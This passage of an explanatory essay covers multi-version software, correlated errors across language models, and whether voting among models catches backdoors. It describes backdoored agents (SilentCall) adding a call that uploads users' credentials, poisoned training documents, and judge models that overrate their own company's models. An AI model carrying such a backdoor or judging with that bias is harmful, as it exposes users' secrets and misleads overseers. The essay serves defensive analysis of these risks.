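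Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of multi-version software, and several of his former students objected that the programmers had followed a casual process, that the problem was small and that the testing was inadequate. They said their own experiment had found hardly any identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input.

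Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this argument, mainly because a later NASA-led study also rejected independence. It tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs, and one of the critics took part. Knight and Leveson had also claimed less than the critics suggested, since they didn't say that voting was useless. In their own data, the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million for one program to 40 per million for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about one per million.

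Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised an objection that does matter for security. He argued that a multi-version system gives a wrong result only if its programs fail in the same way, since otherwise they disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has failed too. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but a retailer can usually stop a software release and investigate, so a check that only reveals disagreement may be enough.

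Life-critical systems require extremely low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that testing cannot justify the assumption that components fail independently at those rates.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. It used the same launch problem, with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. The failures again clustered in a few kinds of bug, but a vote among three programs was still more reliable on average than a single program.

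### How independent language models are

A company that wants a second opinion on its assistant's answers might ask a model from another developer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

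Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Wrong official answers may explain some of this. When the official answer is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right one and be counted as making the same error, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's errors.

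Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translates correlation into a number of votes. If k models have errors with an average correlation of φ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent models would have been wrong together on fewer than one. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model, whereas independent votes would have reached about 94%. With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

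The problem may be somewhat less severe on other tasks. Many of the sentences in this one were ambiguous, and an answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 people. But ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, because human annotators were worth 5.8 votes on the same measure. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are also well behind today's best.

Other tasks give similar results.

- In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software packages were worth about 1.6 independent ones.
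- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. By Kohli's formula, the three are worth about 1.2 votes.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

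Asking one model several times is no substitute for asking different models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, explains that a model given the same prompt again repeats its systematic mistakes. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt didn't solve the problem.

Suppose the retailer has two models decide 1,000 refund requests a month, and each is wrong on 2% of them. If their errors were independent, they would disagree about 39 times a month and both be wrong about once every two and a half months. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, they would disagree about 24 times a month and both be wrong about eight times a month. Staff reviewing the disagreements would have fewer cases to check but would miss more bad decisions.

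### Whether a second model would catch a backdoor

These studies measure honest mistakes, not deliberate backdoors. Wheeler uses this distinction to explain why Knight and Leveson's result doesn't undermine double-compiling. Two programmers may easily misunderstand the same piece of geometry, but a second compiler is extremely unlikely to acquire Thompson's backdoor by accident. Similarly, two models that make the same mistakes about Colombian law don't necessarily respond to the same secret trigger. The value of checking one model against another for backdoors depends mainly on whether an attacker could have reached both through something they share.

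| Components that look independent | What they may share | How both could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two support models from different publishers | A base model | Both inherit a backdoor in its weights |
| Base models from two developers | Text from the same websites | Both learn from the same poisoned documents |
| A model and its checker on one machine | The inference server and its libraries | One bad library alters both answers |
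| Two models from one hub | The hub's accounts and scanners | One stolen credential or scanning gap lets an attacker replace both |
| Two vulnerability scanners | A list of known flaws | Both miss a package that isn't on the list |

A buyer may be unable to find out what two models share. Kim and colleagues found that a model sold by Google and one sold by the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

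If the models really are separate, voting clearly helps against a backdoor, because a trigger that works on one model out of three can't change the vote while the other two agree. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that altering the input doesn't change the majority answer if more than half the models keep giving it. It also reports that committees of models have made automated judges more resistant to prompt injection. This is encouraging, but every model in a committee sees an injected instruction, whereas a backdoor's trigger may affect only one.

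The retailer could apply this to an agent's tool calls by having the software run a call only if two of three models propose it. The backdoored agents in *SilentCall* added a call that uploaded the user's credentials. Clean models from other developers would probably not have proposed that call. But clean models may take different steps to reach the same result, for example by looking up the parcel before the order, so a strict vote would also block useful work.

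Averaging gives less protection than voting. In the earlier formula, a backdoored model's output is g(x) + K·t(x), where K is the strength of the backdoor. Averaging the scores of three models, one of them backdoored, reduces K to K/3, which an attacker can offset by choosing a larger K. In a vote, the backdoored model has one vote however large K is.

The effect of merging the models' weights is harder to predict, because the formula doesn't describe how real networks combine. Models that developers merge by averaging usually share a base model, so a backdoor in the base would be in all of them. Merging can also create a problem. Liu and colleagues planted a token that was harmless in one model but caused trouble when a developer moved it to another.

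A developer could instead split the training data into five parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote of their outputs. If an attacker scattered 250 poisoned documents through the data, each part would then contain about 50, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But 1,250 documents would put about 250 in each part and might plant the backdoor in all five models. The attacker would have to write five times as many documents, but each model would learn from only a fifth of the text. That seems too great a loss of data for a large language model, though the defence may suit a small classifier, which needs less data and takes little compute to train.

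### Comparing answers instead of bits

Double-compiling works because its last step only checks whether two files are identical. Wheeler notes that this is extremely easy, while no general method can decide whether two different programs do the same thing. Comparing models' answers usually poses the harder problem, because two replies to a customer can be equally good, or equally bad, with hardly a sentence in common.

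Companies often use another model to decide whether two answers agree or which one is right. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's answers as the correct ones. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated models from its own company especially strongly. Kohli also cites Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that different families of models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

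A company can avoid part of the problem by asking for answers that software can compare exactly. Each of the retailer's models could return a decision, an amount and the number of the rule it applied, and the software could refer any mismatch to a person. This protects the refund, but the wording of the surrounding text could still leak a secret.

### The voter is a trusted component

The system relies completely on the person or program that compares the components. If three components each fail 1% of the time, independently, a majority vote among them fails about 0.03% of the time. If the voting program fails 0.1% of the time, the total rises to about 0.13%, and the voting program causes more than three-quarters of the failures. Several voting programs would remove this single point of failure, but they would have to agree with one another, which brings back the Byzantine generals problem.

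An attacker can also target the comparison. Wheeler writes that Thompson also altered the disassembler, the tool that turns a binary into readable instructions, to hide the backdoor. Anyone who used that tool to compare two compilers might have missed it. Wheeler recommends that several people run the check separately, using different compilers and systems.

How much we have to trust the comparison step depends on what it compares. A program that compares two hashes can be a few lines long, so a reviewer can read all of it and rewrite it on another machine in minutes. If a language model compares two written answers, the trusted computing base then includes another component as large and as hard to inspect as the ones being checked.
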